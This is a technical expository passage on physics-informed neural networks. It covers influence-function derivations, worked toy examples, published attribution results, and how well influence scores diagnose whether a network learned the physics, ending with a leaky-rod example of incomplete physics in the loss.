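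Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further to output the gravitational force on each planet, using a small number of correct examples. Its forces were poor, although a network that already represented the physics should have learned this easily. A program that searches for formulas found a different law in each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, where $m_1$ is one of the two masses, and three of the five did not involve distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

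These strange formulas suggest that the network had no consistent force law for the new task. They are probably not laws that the network uses, because a formula search always returns something, and we would expect it to return unrelated formulas for different samples if no simple law fits.

The test was also harder for the network than for the comparison model. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass cancels out of its equation of motion, so it is almost impossible to infer from the planet's path. In principle, it could be inferred from the planet's pull on the sun, but a planet like Jupiter moves the sun by only about 0.005 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the sun), and the network received positions rounded to bins 0.014 AU wide. This could explain errors in the size of the force, but not why most of the formulas left out distance,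 which was available from the network's input.

The rounding also hid much of the effect of gravity. If we predict the next weekly position of a planet like the Earth by repeating its last weekly step, gravity makes the prediction wrong by about 0.0145 AU, which is about one bin. The last few positions therefore contain little usable information about the force, so the network benefits from fitting a curve to a long stretch of the orbit instead.

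Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, also trace the failure to how Vafa and colleagues set up the network. Each bin started as an unrelated symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues found that the original network had learned this only roughly. They replaced the bins with continuous coordinates and added noise to the positions during training, so that small errors would not build up in a rollout.

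The resulting network learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. Also restricting its input to the most recent positions led it to develop internal representations of the force, as in Newton's theory. This makes sense because Newton's law needs only the current position and velocity, which two closely spaced positions can supply. The orbits were simpler, with a single planet and the same solar mass every time. Vafa and colleagues caution that finding a quantity inside a network does not prove that the network uses it.

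A network that fits ellipses and one that calculates forces can both predict an undisturbed orbit perfectly, so more tests on such orbits will not distinguish them. A tester can tell them apart by editing the input so that a sudden push changes the planet's speed halfway through. Under Newton's law, the new orbit depends only on the position and velocity after the push, so a network that fits one ellipse to the whole path will predict the wrong orbit.

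## How can a prediction be traced back to training points and boundary conditions?

Suppose a PINN predicts 40 degrees in the middle of the rod, and we want to know how much this depends on one collocation point. The direct method is to leave the point out, retrain the network and see how the prediction changes. Doing this for every point takes too long. Even for the small Burgers network described earlier, which trained in about a minute on some 10,000 points, this would take about a week.

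Influence functions estimate these changes from a single trained network. Statisticians first used them in 1974 to study robust estimators, and Naujoks and colleagues adapted them to PINNs. Removing a collocation point stops training from penalising the residual there.

### Deriving the influence function

Write the training loss as an average over $N$ points,

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}L_i(\theta),$$

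where $L_i$ is the squared residual or boundary error at point $i$. Assume that training has reached parameters $\hat\theta$ at which the loss is stationary, so $\nabla\mathcal L(\hat\theta)=0$.

Now reduce the weight of point $i$ by a small amount $\epsilon$. The loss becomes $\mathcal L-\epsilon L_i$, and its stationary point $\theta(\epsilon)$ satisfies

$$\nabla\mathcal L(\theta(\epsilon))-\epsilon\,\nabla L_i(\theta(\epsilon))=0 .$$

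Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ and setting $\epsilon=0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}=\nabla L_i(\hat\theta),$$

where $H=\nabla^2\mathcal L(\hat\theta)$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The point's full weight is $1/N$, so removing it corresponds to $\epsilon=1/N$. By the chain rule, the estimated change in a prediction $f$ is

$$I_i(f)=\frac1N\,\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L_i .$$

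Each factor has a simple meaning:

- $\nabla L_i$ is the point's pull on the parameters. If $L_i=r_i^2$, it equals $2r_i\nabla r_i$, so a point with zero residual has no pull.
- $H^{-1}$ turns this pull into a movement of the parameters. They move little in directions where the loss curves steeply and a lot where it is nearly flat.
- $\nabla f$ turns the movement into a change in the prediction.

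Here, a positive influence means that removing the point raises the prediction. The published formulas leave out the factor $1/N$. The 2024 version of the paper by Naujoks and colleagues has no minus sign, like the formula above, but the 2026 version has one, so a positive value there means that adding the point raises the prediction.

### A problem with three points

The trial solution $u=\theta x$ has the same slope $\theta$ everywhere, so it cannot satisfy $u'=f$ at three points where $f$ is 1, 2 and 6. Minimising the average of $(\theta-f_i)^2$ gives the mean of the three values, $\hat\theta=3$.

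The Hessian is 2, and the gradient of the third point's loss is $2(3-6)=-6$. The estimated change in $\theta$ on removing this point is therefore

$$\frac13\cdot\frac12\cdot(-6)=-1 .$$

Fitting the other two points gives $\theta=1.5$, so the true change is $-1.5$. The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of the original loss. Removing the third point also removes a third of that curvature, so $\theta$ moves further than estimated.

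With $N$ points, the estimate in this problem is $(\hat\theta-f_i)/N$ and the true change is $(\hat\theta-f_i)/(N-1)$. The true change is 50% larger than the estimate for three points and 0.1% larger for 1,000. Naujoks and colleagues derive a similar result for general networks, in which the error of the estimate shrinks like $1/N^2$. They assume that the loss is smooth and stationary and has an invertible Hessian.

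The influences of the other two points are $2/3$ and $1/3$, so all three add up to zero. This happens at any stationary point, because the gradients of the individual losses cancel there. The same sum can be used to check a real network with almost no extra computation. If the influences of all the training points do not add up to nearly zero, training had not converged.

### Splitting influence by loss term and region

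The influence formula is linear in the loss, so influence splits into the same equation, boundary and initial parts as the loss. A single point can contribute to several loss terms. In an incompressible flow, for example, each interior point usually has one residual for the momentum equations and another for the divergence.

Let $I^k$ be the part of a point's influence that comes from loss term $k$. The 2026 version by Naujoks and colleagues defines the share of each term and a cancellation score:

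$$s_k=\frac{|I^k|}{\sum_j|I^j|},\qquad \kappa=1-\frac{\big|\sum_j I^j\big|}{\sum_j|I^j|}.$$

If the momentum term contributes 0.3 to the influence on a velocity and the divergence term contributes $-0.2$, their shares are 60% and 40%. The cancellation score is $1-0.1/0.5=0.8$, which means that the parts largely cancel and removing the point would change the velocity by only 0.1. A score of 0 means that all the parts act in the same direction. In the 2026 experiments, the score was low at most test points.

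The target $f$ can be any differentiable quantity, such as a velocity, the drag on a cylinder or one of the loss terms. If $f$ is a loss term, the influence estimates whether removing a training point would increase or reduce the violation that the term measures.

The influence of a region is the sum of the influences of its points. In the three-point problem, the first two points together have an influence of $+1$ and the third has $-1$. If we split the training set into any two regions, their influences cancel in the same way once training has converged, so we cannot tell from the signed totals which region matters more. Naujoks and colleagues therefore add up absolute values in their experiments on cylinder flow and time-dependent equations. This makes regions comparable, but we can no longer tell whether their points raise or lower the prediction.

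### Removing a boundary condition or changing its value

Now let the trial solution be $u=a+bx$, with the same three conditions on the slope and a penalty $(a-h)^2$ for missing the prescribed value $h$ at the left end. Training gives $a=h$ and $b=3$. The boundary error is then zero, so the gradient of the penalty is zero and so is the boundary point's estimated influence.

But without the boundary condition, $a$ could take any value, because the other conditions fix only the slope. The estimate is correct only in the sense that the solution doesn't change if we remove the condition and continue training from the current solution. If we train again from a different start, the whole solution may shift up or down. So a point with little estimated influence may still be needed to determine the solution.

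This matters for accurate PINNs, whose residuals and boundary errors are small everywhere. All influences on their predictions tend to be small too, and the relative sizes of these influences depend partly on where the remaining errors are.

For a boundary condition, it is often more useful to ask how the prediction would change if the prescribed value changed. If a number $\rho$ appears in the loss, the same derivation gives

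$$\frac{df}{d\rho}=-\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\rho}\nabla\mathcal L .$$

Naujoks and colleagues propose this for coefficients in the PDE, and it also works for boundary values. In the example, setting $\rho=h$ shows that raising the prescribed value by 1 raises the whole solution by 1, which is correct. The method can also test how a PINN responds to its boundary data, even though those data are not inputs to the network.

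For the rod that starts at $\sin\pi x$ with its ends held at zero, one could take $\rho=D$. The exact solution is $e^{-\pi^2Dt}\sin\pi x$, so its derivative with respect to $D$ at $D=1$ should be $-\pi^2t\,e^{-\pi^2t}\sin\pi x$.

### Computing influence in a large network

The Hessian has one row and one column for each parameter. The network that Naujoks and colleagues used for cylinder flow in 2024 has about 13,000 parameters, so its Hessian has around 170 million entries, which a computer can still store. A network with 10 million parameters would have a Hessian with 100 trillion entries.

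Fortunately, the formula needs only the vector $s=H^{-1}\nabla f$. Once we have $s$ for a prediction, each training point takes only its own loss gradient and a dot product. Software can multiply the Hessian by any vector without storing the matrix, because

$$Hv=\nabla\big(\nabla\mathcal L^{\top}v\big)$$

for a fixed vector $v$. One way to find $s$ is to repeat the step $s_{k+1}=\nabla f+(I-H)s_k$. With $H=0.5$ and $\nabla f=1$, this gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching the correct value of 2. For a real network, one first has to rescale $H$ so that the steps do not diverge. The Arnoldi method, which Naujoks and colleagues used in their later work, instead uses such products to find the directions of strongest curvature and inverts the Hessian only in those.

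### When the Hessian has no inverse

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) name non-invertible Hessians as one of the main obstacles to using influence functions in deep networks, in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*. In the three-point problem, this obstacle arises if we write the slope as $\alpha+\beta$ instead of $\theta$. Only the sum matters, so raising $\alpha$ while lowering $\beta$ by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. The loss has no curvature in that direction, so the Hessian has no inverse, although the prediction is as well determined as before.

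The usual remedy is damping, which replaces $H$ with $H+\lambda I$ for a small positive $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 5% of the largest curvature, the estimated change in the slope goes from $-1$ to about $-0.95$. The distortion is much greater in flatter directions. If a direction's curvature is 1% of the largest, the same damping cuts that direction's contribution to the influence to a sixth of its undamped value. Damping can therefore change which points appear most influential, so it is worth repeating the calculation with a different $\lambda$.

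Kreer and colleagues calculate influence without inverting the Hessian. They sample many sets of parameters near the trained ones and use statistics of the loss over these samples.

Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime*, prove that the error of their influence calculation becomes as small as desired for a sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU network with a regularised squared loss. The result does not carry over directly to a typical PINN, which has smooth activations, more layers and a loss that contains derivatives of the output.

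### Unfinished training and large groups of points

As earlier sections showed, PINN training often stops too soon. Suppose it stops at $\theta=4$ in the three-point problem. The third point's gradient is then $-4$ instead of $-6$, so its estimated influence is $-0.67$ instead of $-1$. The three influences now add up to 1, which is the distance from $\theta$ to its optimum.

Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, derive a correction for this. They replace $\nabla L_i$ with

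$$\nabla L_i+\nabla^2L_i\,\Delta\theta,$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the estimated change in the parameters if training continued on all the points. Here $\Delta\theta=-1$ and $\nabla^2L_i=2$, so the corrected gradient is $-4-2=-6$ and the estimate returns to $-1$. In a real network, $\Delta\theta$ is itself an approximation.

Another option is to follow training itself. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* divides training into segments and approximates the gradients and Hessians within each. The result roughly agrees with influence functions when training has converged, but the method also applies when it has not. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* reports that one example's influence on another can peak sharply or change sign as a network learns. Two PINNs may therefore have different influence patterns only because they were stopped at different stages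 of training.

Removing many points at once causes a different error. If we remove both the second and third points, the slope falls from 3 to 1, a change of $-2$. Adding their influences gives $1/3-1=-2/3$, a third of the true change. In this problem, the estimate equals the true change multiplied by the fraction of points that remain. The estimate is therefore 90% of the true change when we remove 10% of the points and 50% when we remove half, however many points there are.

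The same problem arises when removing an entire loss term. Naujoks and colleagues give a formula for this and state that its error shrinks like $1/N^2$, as for a single point. But the number of points in the term normally grows with $N$, so removing the term remains a large change to the loss. The estimate may still indicate the direction of the effect, but there is no reason to expect its size to become accurate with more points.

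### How well do the estimates match retraining?

For linear models, influence estimates agree well with the result of removing a training point and retraining, but for neural networks the agreement is often poor. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) tested networks on standard datasets, from flower measurements to ImageNet photographs, and found that the accuracy of the estimates depended strongly on the network's depth, width and regularisation.

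*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) splits the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. It concludes that the estimates approximate the effect of starting from the trained network and reducing its fit to one point, while keeping the parameters and the other predictions close to their current values. Retraining from scratch can lead to a quite different network.

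Retraining is also a noisy standard, because two PINNs with different random starts can differ by far more than the effect of one point among thousands. Wei and colleagues therefore continue training the same network with and without the point, take the difference, and average it over several random orderings of the data. They compared eight attribution methods with this standard on tables, images and text. Simpler methods that ignore the Hessian sometimes matched the standard closely at first but became worse as training continued. Influence functions were more stable but never as accurate as the simpler methods at their best.

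The evidence for PINNs is more favourable, though there is less of it. In the 2026 tests by Naujoks and colleagues, the Arnoldi estimates agreed with a direct calculation of the change near the trained network, and did much better than gradients alone. This is evidence that the estimates describe the trained network, but it does not show that a PINN trained from scratch without the point would change in the same way.

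PINNs are usually small enough for users to check influence estimates themselves. Users can pick a few points with high, medium and low estimated influence, continue training with and without each one, and compare the changes in the prediction with the estimates.

### Using influence to choose new points

If the estimates identify points that matter, they should also help decide where to put new ones. Naujoks, Krasowski and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Influence Functions for Resampling Data in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, tested this on five equations, with all boundary and initial conditions built into the network. Each cycle had three steps:

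1. Draw 10,000 random candidate points and estimate how much adding each would change the average squared residual on a separate set of test points.
2. Choose new training points at random, favouring candidates with a large estimated effect in either direction.
3. Train for 1,000 steps with Adam and 1,000 with L-BFGS.

They started with 1,000 points and ran 100 cycles, each time either adding 10 points or replacing the whole set. For the diffusion equation, they started with 30 points and added one at a time. They compared this with choosing points at random and with a standard method that favours points with large residuals. The table gives average relative errors over ten runs.

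| Equation | Fixed points | Add: random | Add: residual | Add: influence | Replace: random | Replace: residual | Replace: influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 0.063% | 0.0047% | 0.0029% | 0.0043% | 0.035% | 0.058% | 0.072% |
| Allen–Cahn | 0.76% | 0.75% | 0.25% | 0.61% | 4.9% | 0.67% | 0.64% |
| Burgers | 8.1% | 7.7% | 0.065% | 0.17% | 20% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Wave | 13% | 7.2% | 0.037% | 0.042% | 78% | 28% | 2.0% |
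| Drift–diffusion | 0.33% | 0.33% | 0.27% | 0.30% | 0.46% | 0.42% | 0.39% |

Choosing points by influence greatly reduced the error for the Burgers and wave equations. But the residual method did better on all five equations when adding points, and it needs much less computation because it doesn't use the Hessian. Influence did better on four of the five equations when replacing points. Its largest advantage was on the wave equation, where the residual method's results varied so much that a few bad runs could explain most of the gap.

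Naujoks and colleagues also tried the influence formula without the inverse Hessian. The full formula gave a lower error in nine of ten comparisons, so the Hessian seems to add useful information. The results are weaker evidence about whether the estimates have the correct sign, because the method also picks points that are predicted to increase the loss. Naujoks and colleagues hoped these points would help the network escape poor solutions.

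### Influence when a constraint is built in

A built-in constraint changes how a training point can affect the output. Attari, Fan and Royset (2026), in *Understanding Data Influence in Transportation Networks*, studied this for a neural network that forecasts hourly traffic on 318 stretches of freeway around Sacramento. The flows it predicts into and out of a junction must differ by a fixed amount. This constraint resembles a conservation law, although the network does not solve a PDE.

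Suppose two consecutive stretches of road must carry the same flow, and the network's raw forecasts are 100 and 110 vehicles per hour. The constraint layer moves them to the nearest equal pair, 105 and 105. If the measured flows are 120 and 110, the errors in the adjusted forecasts are $-15$ and $-5$. Training can correct the part they share, $-10$ on both stretches. It cannot correct the remaining $-5$ and $+5$, because the layer always makes the two forecasts equal. Attari and colleagues therefore calculate every gradient through the constraint layer, which removes the part that training cannot correct.

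They measure what remains as a share of the squared gradient, which in this example is $200/250=80\%$. In their network, the average was 92%, ranging from 89% at night to 95% in the morning rush hour. For comparison, a gradient in a random direction would keep about 81% on average, because the network has 62 constraints on 318 outputs.

Attari and colleagues tested their ranking of sensor stations by hiding the data from the ten highest-ranked stations during training. The average error rose by roughly half, and the root-mean-square error more than doubled. Hiding the ten lowest-ranked stations made little difference.

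This is weaker support for influence functions than it appears. The ranking measures how strongly each station's forecast responds to certain parameter changes, not what happens when its data are removed. It also largely follows traffic volume, since 26 of its top 30 stations are among the 30 busiest. Hiding the ten busiest stations would show whether the influence calculation adds anything to a traffic count. Attari and colleagues also restored the hidden inputs for the test, so some of the error may come from inputs the network had not learned to use.

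A PINN with built-in boundary values has no boundary points to remove. The built-in formula fixes the output on the boundary, so interior points have no influence there, as at $x=0$ in the three-point problem. To see how such a network depends on its boundary conditions, we have to vary the prescribed values. These appear both in the loss and directly in the output, so the derivative of the prediction with respect to them has an extra term for the direct effect.

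## Do influence patterns show that a network has learned the physics?

A cylinder in a channel disturbs the flow around it, so we might expect a PINN's predictions for this flow to depend heavily on the training points near the cylinder. We can check this with influence functions. In 2024, Naujoks and colleagues turned two such expectations into scores and calculated them for one good network and two faulty ones.

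### Three networks for one flow

The channel is 2.2 metres long and 0.41 metres wide, with a cylinder of radius 0.05 metres near its left end. Fluid enters from the left, and the flow is steady. All three networks have four layers of 64 neurons and predict the horizontal velocity, the vertical velocity and the pressure. They differ in their training:

- The good network had 7,500 interior points, 2,500 boundary points and the correct equations. It agreed well with a reference solution.
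- The sparse network had the correct equations but only a fifth as many points, and its predictions were poor.
- The no-convection network had as many points as the good one, but its equations lacked the term for how the moving fluid carries its horizontal momentum along.

Let $I_i(z)$ be the influence of training point $i$ on the prediction at a test point $z$. The region score is the share of influence that comes from a region $\Xi$, here a disc with 1.5 times the cylinder's radius:

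$$R(z)=\frac{\sum_{i\in\Xi}|I_i(z)|}{\sum_i|I_i(z)|}.$$

The direction score is meant to show whether influence follows the flow. As printed, it is

$$D(z)=\frac{\sum_{i:\,x_i>x_z}|I_i(z)|}{\sum_i|I_i(z)|},$$

where $x_i$ and $x_z$ are the distances of the two points from the inlet. The table gives averages over about 38,000 test points. In the last two rows, the influence is on a loss instead of a prediction.

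| Quantity | Direction: good | Direction: sparse | Direction: no convection | Region: good | Region: sparse | Region: no convection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal velocity | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Vertical velocity | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Pressure | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Boundary loss | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
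| Total loss | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

The good network has the highest region score in every row. The direction score distinguishes the no-convection network, but barely separates the good network from the sparse one. For pressure, the sparse network scores higher than the good one, 0.87 to 0.83. Naujoks and colleagues trained only one network of each kind, so differences of a few hundredths may be due to chance.

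Maps of the good network's most influential points show them near the inflow, near the outflow and especially around the cylinder. The sparse network depended too much on the upper left boundary. The no-convection network had learned the wrong equations, but its map still looked reasonable, with much of the influence around the cylinder.

### What would evenly spread influence score?

The baseline for the region score is the value it would have if every training point had the same influence, which is the fraction of training points in the disc. The part of the disc outside the cylinder covers about 1.1% of the fluid, so it contains about 82 of the 7,500 interior points. If the boundary points are evenly spaced, about 142 of the 2,500 lie on the cylinder. Together these are 2.2% of all points, so the baseline is 0.022.

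For horizontal velocity, the good network's score is about ten times this baseline, and the no-convection network's is about six times. All three networks, including the two that are wrong, therefore depend unusually strongly on the area around the cylinder. A high region score would not have identified the good network without a comparison with the other two.

The direction score has a baseline of 0.5 if the test points are evenly spread along the channel, since an average test point then has half the training points on each side. But Naujoks and colleagues do not say how the test points are distributed. If they were all next to the cylinder, about 91% of the channel would lie downstream of them, and the printed formula would give 0.91 for evenly spread influence. A score of 0.80 would then mean less dependence on downstream points than expected by chance.

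### Which direction does the score measure?

The printed formula adds up the influence of training points downstream of the prediction, so a score of 0.80 would mean that 80% of the influence on a prediction comes from further down the channel. The text gives a high score the opposite meaning, that training points mainly influence predictions downstream of them. From this it concludes that the good and sparse networks have learned how the flow depends on preceding points.

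The appendix does not redefine the score. The 2026 version of the paper uses a score of the same form for time, in which a low value means dependence on the past. That interpretation is correct for a formula of this form, so either the 2024 formula or its interpretation must be wrong.

The region scores suggest that the error is in the printed formula rather than the text. If the test points are evenly spread, about 88% of them lie downstream of the disc around the cylinder, and the formula ignores the disc's influence on those points. In the good network, the disc accounts for 28% of the influence on pressure. If that share is similar at every test point, the formula cannot give a direction score above $1-0.88\times0.28\approx0.75$, even if all other influence comes from downstream. The reported score is 0.83, so Naujoks and colleagues probably counted upstream influence, as the text says.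 This argument fails if the test points cluster near the inlet, but the published code should show which direction they counted.

Even if the text is right, the score rewards upstream influence, which is a doubtful test for pressure. The inflow fixes how much fluid passes through the channel, and the outflow condition fixes the pressure at the outlet. The pressure anywhere else equals the outlet pressure plus the pressure needed to push the fluid from there to the outlet. A second cylinder near the outlet, for example, would raise the pressure all the way back to the inlet. Pressure should therefore depend strongly on what lies downstream, so the sparse network's higher score is no reason to prefer it.

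The assumption is more reasonable for horizontal velocity, because the fluid carries its momentum downstream. Removing the convection term from the equations should therefore weaken the dependence on upstream points, and the score did fall from 0.80 to 0.71. But if the baseline is 0.5, about 70% of the good network's excess over the baseline remained without that term, so most of it must come from something else, perhaps the prescribed inflow at the left end.

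### Time scores in the 2026 version

The version that Naujoks and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 covers five time-dependent equations and two steady ones. For the time-dependent equations, it defines a score $\eta$ as the share of influence that comes from training points later than the prediction, averaged over test points. If all influence came from the past, $\eta$ would be 0.

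The baseline is again the score for evenly spread influence. If time runs from 0 to 1 and the test points are evenly spread over it, the baseline equals the average time of the training points. This is slightly below 0.5 because all the initial-condition points are at time 0.

The following scores come from the Paper Notes website's machine-written summary of the paper by Naujoks and colleagues, so they could contain copying errors. Each score is an average over ten random seeds for one type of network, and the ranges appear to be standard deviations.

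| Equation | Evenly spread | Well-trained networks | Poorly trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.46 | 0.33 ± 0.02 | 0.26 ± 0.06 |
| Allen–Cahn | 0.43 | 0.50 ± 0.02 | 0.32 ± 0.05 |
| Burgers | 0.43 | 0.41 ± 0.02 | 0.28 ± 0.02 |
| Drift–diffusion | 0.46 | 0.46 ± 0.04 | 0.21 ± 0.06 |
| Wave | 0.43 | 0.41 ± 0.03 | 0.11 ± 0.02 |

The poorly trained networks depend more on the past for all five equations. In the well-trained networks, influence is spread almost evenly over time, except for the heat equation. Naujoks and colleagues write in their lay summary that poorly trained models "cling to their starting conditions", while well-trained ones use the whole problem.

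The paper also splits the influence by loss term. According to the same summary, the initial condition's share falls over time in well-trained networks but stays high or levels off in poorly trained ones, whose output is often trivial. The differences persisted with three optimisers. The scores also changed gradually as the number of training points increased, so there is no sharp boundary between a failed network and a good one.

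The score separates well-trained networks from failed ones much better for some equations than others. For the wave equation, the two groups' scores are about 0.3 apart and hardly vary between seeds. For the heat equation, a network with a score of 0.30 could belong to either group. No single threshold works for all equations either, because a score of 0.32 would be normal for a well-trained network on the heat equation and typical of a failed one on Allen–Cahn.

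### Why specialists expected the opposite

A rod's temperature at noon depends on its temperature at 11 a.m., but not on what happens to it at 1 p.m. It seems natural to expect a network that has learned the heat equation to show the same pattern, with points at earlier times having most of the influence on each prediction.

Experience with training seemed to support this. An ordinary PINN loss penalises the residual at all times simultaneously, so the network can start fitting the equation at late times before it has the early solution right. *Causality-guided adaptive sampling method for physics-informed neural networks* (2024) calls this a serious violation of temporal causality. Causal training addresses it by dividing time into slices and giving slice $i$ the weight

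$$w_i=\exp\Big(-\epsilon\sum_{k<i}\mathcal L_k\Big),$$

where $\mathcal L_k$ is the loss in an earlier slice and $\epsilon$ is a positive constant. Suppose there are ten slices, $\epsilon=1$ and each slice has a loss of 0.5. The first slice has weight 1 and the tenth only 0.011, so the network learns the early solution first. Once the loss in each slice has fallen to 0.01, the tenth has a weight of 0.91.

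*Real-time physics-informed reconstruction of transient fields using sensor guidance* (2025) explains that a larger $\epsilon$ concentrates training more strongly on early times. It also says that the method speeds up convergence and lowers the risk of trivial solutions. *Curriculum Learning of Physics-Informed Neural Networks based on Spatial Correlation* (2026) describes two methods related to time marching. One trains first on a short time window, then extends it to the full time span. The other enlarges the window gradually and uses the network's earlier predictions as training labels for the part already covered.

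However, these schemes control the order in which a network learns, while an influence function describes the network after training. By the end of successful causal training, all the loss weights are close to 1, so the loss is nearly the same as in ordinary training. Influence is calculated from this final loss and the final parameters, without using the order in which the network learned. Training in time order can therefore help a network find the right solution without making influence flow only from past to future.

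### Influence without physical cause

The three-point problem from the previous section shows how a later point can influence an earlier prediction. Let $u(0)=0$, and place the three points at times 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, where $f$ is 1, 2 and 6. Physically, $u(1)$ depends only on $f$ before time 1.

But with the trial solution $u=\theta t$, removing the last point lowers the slope everywhere, so the prediction for time 1 falls from 3 to 1.5. The last point affects this prediction because the same parameter, $\theta$, determines the solution at every time. Similarly, if we fit one smooth curve to a year of temperatures, the December readings can shift the curve in March, even though December's weather has no effect on March's.

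In this example the trial solution is also wrong, because a single slope cannot fit all three values. But the same thing can happen with a perfect solution. Suppose $f=3$ at all times, so the exact solution is $u=3t$. The trial solution above and one with a separate slope for each unit of time both give this solution with zero loss. If we then raise $f$ by 0.3 at the last point and retrain, the first trial solution's prediction for time 1 rises by 0.1, while the second's does not change.

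The two trial solutions produce identical outputs but respond differently to a change in the problem. We therefore cannot tell from the output which kind we have, and the output can be correct even if it has a non-physical dependence on later points. A PINN shares its parameters across all times, like the first trial solution, but it is much more flexible, so it may behave more like the second.

### Influence also depends on the remaining error

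A point with zero residual has no influence, as we saw. More generally, suppose the equation has a source term with value $s_i$ at point $i$, and the residual is $r_i$. The influence formula from the previous section then gives

$$I_i=r_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_i},$$

where $f$ is now the prediction of interest. So the influence is the residual at the point multiplied by how strongly the prediction responds to the source there. For the last point in the example with values 1, 2 and 6, the residual is $3-6=-3$ and the slope responds by $1/3$, which gives the influence of $-1$ found earlier.

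This may explain the result that surprised specialists. Some failed PINNs, like the one for the convection equation, output zero at later times. The residual is zero there, so those points have no influence. All the influence comes from early points and the initial condition, which lowers $\eta$. In a well-trained network, small residuals remain at all times, so points at all times can have some influence.

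If this explanation is correct, a low $\eta$ partly reflects where the remaining residuals are, and a plot of the residual against time might show the same failure with much less computation. Residuals could also explain the cylinder scores. The flow changes most rapidly near the cylinder, so larger residuals may remain there, and these alone would raise the region score. A tester can check this by calculating the region's share of the total absolute residual. If that share is also about 23%, the region score is weak evidence that the network has learned that the cylinder matters.

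The response $\partial f/\partial s_i$ is a more direct physical test, because it does not depend on the size of the residual in this way. For the heated rod, it estimates how the predicted temperature at a given time would change if we added a little heat at a chosen place and time and continued training. We know from the physics that heat added after the time of the prediction should change nothing, and that heat added earlier should never cool the rod. Testers can check a few of these estimates by changing the source and continuing training.

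### What a score can support

The scores are most useful for comparing networks trained on the same problem. A tester could train several networks, identify some good ones by comparing them with a reference solution, and use their scores as the normal range. A new network that scores far outside this range probably has a problem. For example, a wave-equation network that scores $\eta=0.11$ would deserve investigation, because well-trained ones score about 0.41. Including networks with deliberate faults, as Naujoks and colleagues did, also helps show which faults the score can detect.

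The normal range may not apply to a new problem that has no reference solution. It varies between equations, as the time scores show, and could change with the placement of the training points or the size of the network. Differences between two architectures may partly reflect errors in the influence estimates, whose accuracy varies with the architecture.

A normal score does not prove the solution is correct. Naujoks and colleagues say that passing one of their tests means only that the network does not fail in the respect tested, and that a test based on a wrong assumption can mislead. Suppose someone trains a PINN for the heat equation with a value of $D$ that is 10% too high. The temperatures will be wrong, but the network's influence pattern over time could still look much like that of a correct network. A comparison with measured temperatures would catch the mistake more reliably.

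Some researchers look for physical structure inside the network instead. *A Graph-Based Inspection and Intervention Tool for Assessing Mechanistic Learning in PINNs* (2026) tests whether a trained network is consistent with known physical relationships, including at times increasingly far beyond its training range. It argues that even a network with a near-zero residual and a low error may have hidden layers that bear little relation to the causes at work in the system. An accurate output is enough for someone who needs only the solution the network was trained to represent, but the internal structure matters more to someone who wants to use the network beyond its training range, where the loss never penalised its errors.

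## What goes wrong when only part of the physics is in the loss?

Suppose the insulation around the rod leaks, so the rod also loses heat through its sides, in proportion to how much warmer it is than its surroundings. If we measure temperatures relative to the surroundings, the true equation is

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}=D\,\frac{\partial^2u}{\partial x^2}-k\,u,$$

where $k$ sets the strength of the leak. An engineer who doesn't know about the leak trains a PINN with the ordinary heat equation in its loss, and fits the diffusion constant $D'$ to measured temperatures. This is partly encoded physics: the loss contains some of the governing requirements but not all of them.

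### How physics gets left out

Physics can be incomplete in several ways, and more than one can occur in the same solver.

- The equation lacks a term, like the leak here or the convection term that one of the cylinder networks above was missing.
- A material law or closure is wrong. A material law relates quantities such as stress and deformation, and a closure is a formula for effects too small to resolve, such as turbulent eddies. An engineer might assume constant viscosity for a fluid that thickens when stirred.
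- A parameter is unknown, and training fits it to data. Its fitted value can then compensate for another mistake.
- A law is in the loss, but its penalty is too weak to enforce it.
- A law is not in the loss at all. The residual of Burgers' equation, for example, does not include the entropy condition that rules out the false moving jump.

If testers know that a law is missing from the loss or weakly enforced, they can directly measure how far the output violates it. A wrong equation is harder to catch because testers believe it is correct.

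### A perfect fit to the wrong equation

Let the rod have length 1, with $D=0.1$, $k=1$, both ends kept at zero and a starting temperature of $\sin\pi x$. The true temperature is $e^{-(D\pi^2+k)t}\sin\pi x$, a hump that keeps its shape and decays at a rate of 1.987. The heat equation gives the same hump with a decay rate of $D'\pi^2$, so the two agree exactly if

$$D'=D+\frac{k}{\pi^2}\approx 0.201 .$$

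The fitted diffusion constant is twice the true one because it includes the effect of the leak. The table shows the results of various checks on a network that has learned this solution perfectly.

| Check | Network | True rod | Pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual of the heat equation with $D'$ | 0 | – | Yes |
| End temperatures | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Decay rate in held-out data from the same experiment | 1.987 | 1.987 | Yes |
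| Error in the heat balance, with flows computed from $D'$ | 0 | – | Yes |
| Heat flow out of the two ends at the start | 1.26 | 0.63 | No |
| Decay rate when the rod starts at $\sin2\pi x$ | 7.95 | 4.95 | No |
| Decay rate of a uniform temperature with insulated ends | 0 | 1 | No |

(For the last two checks, the engineer has to train new PINNs with the same $D'$.)

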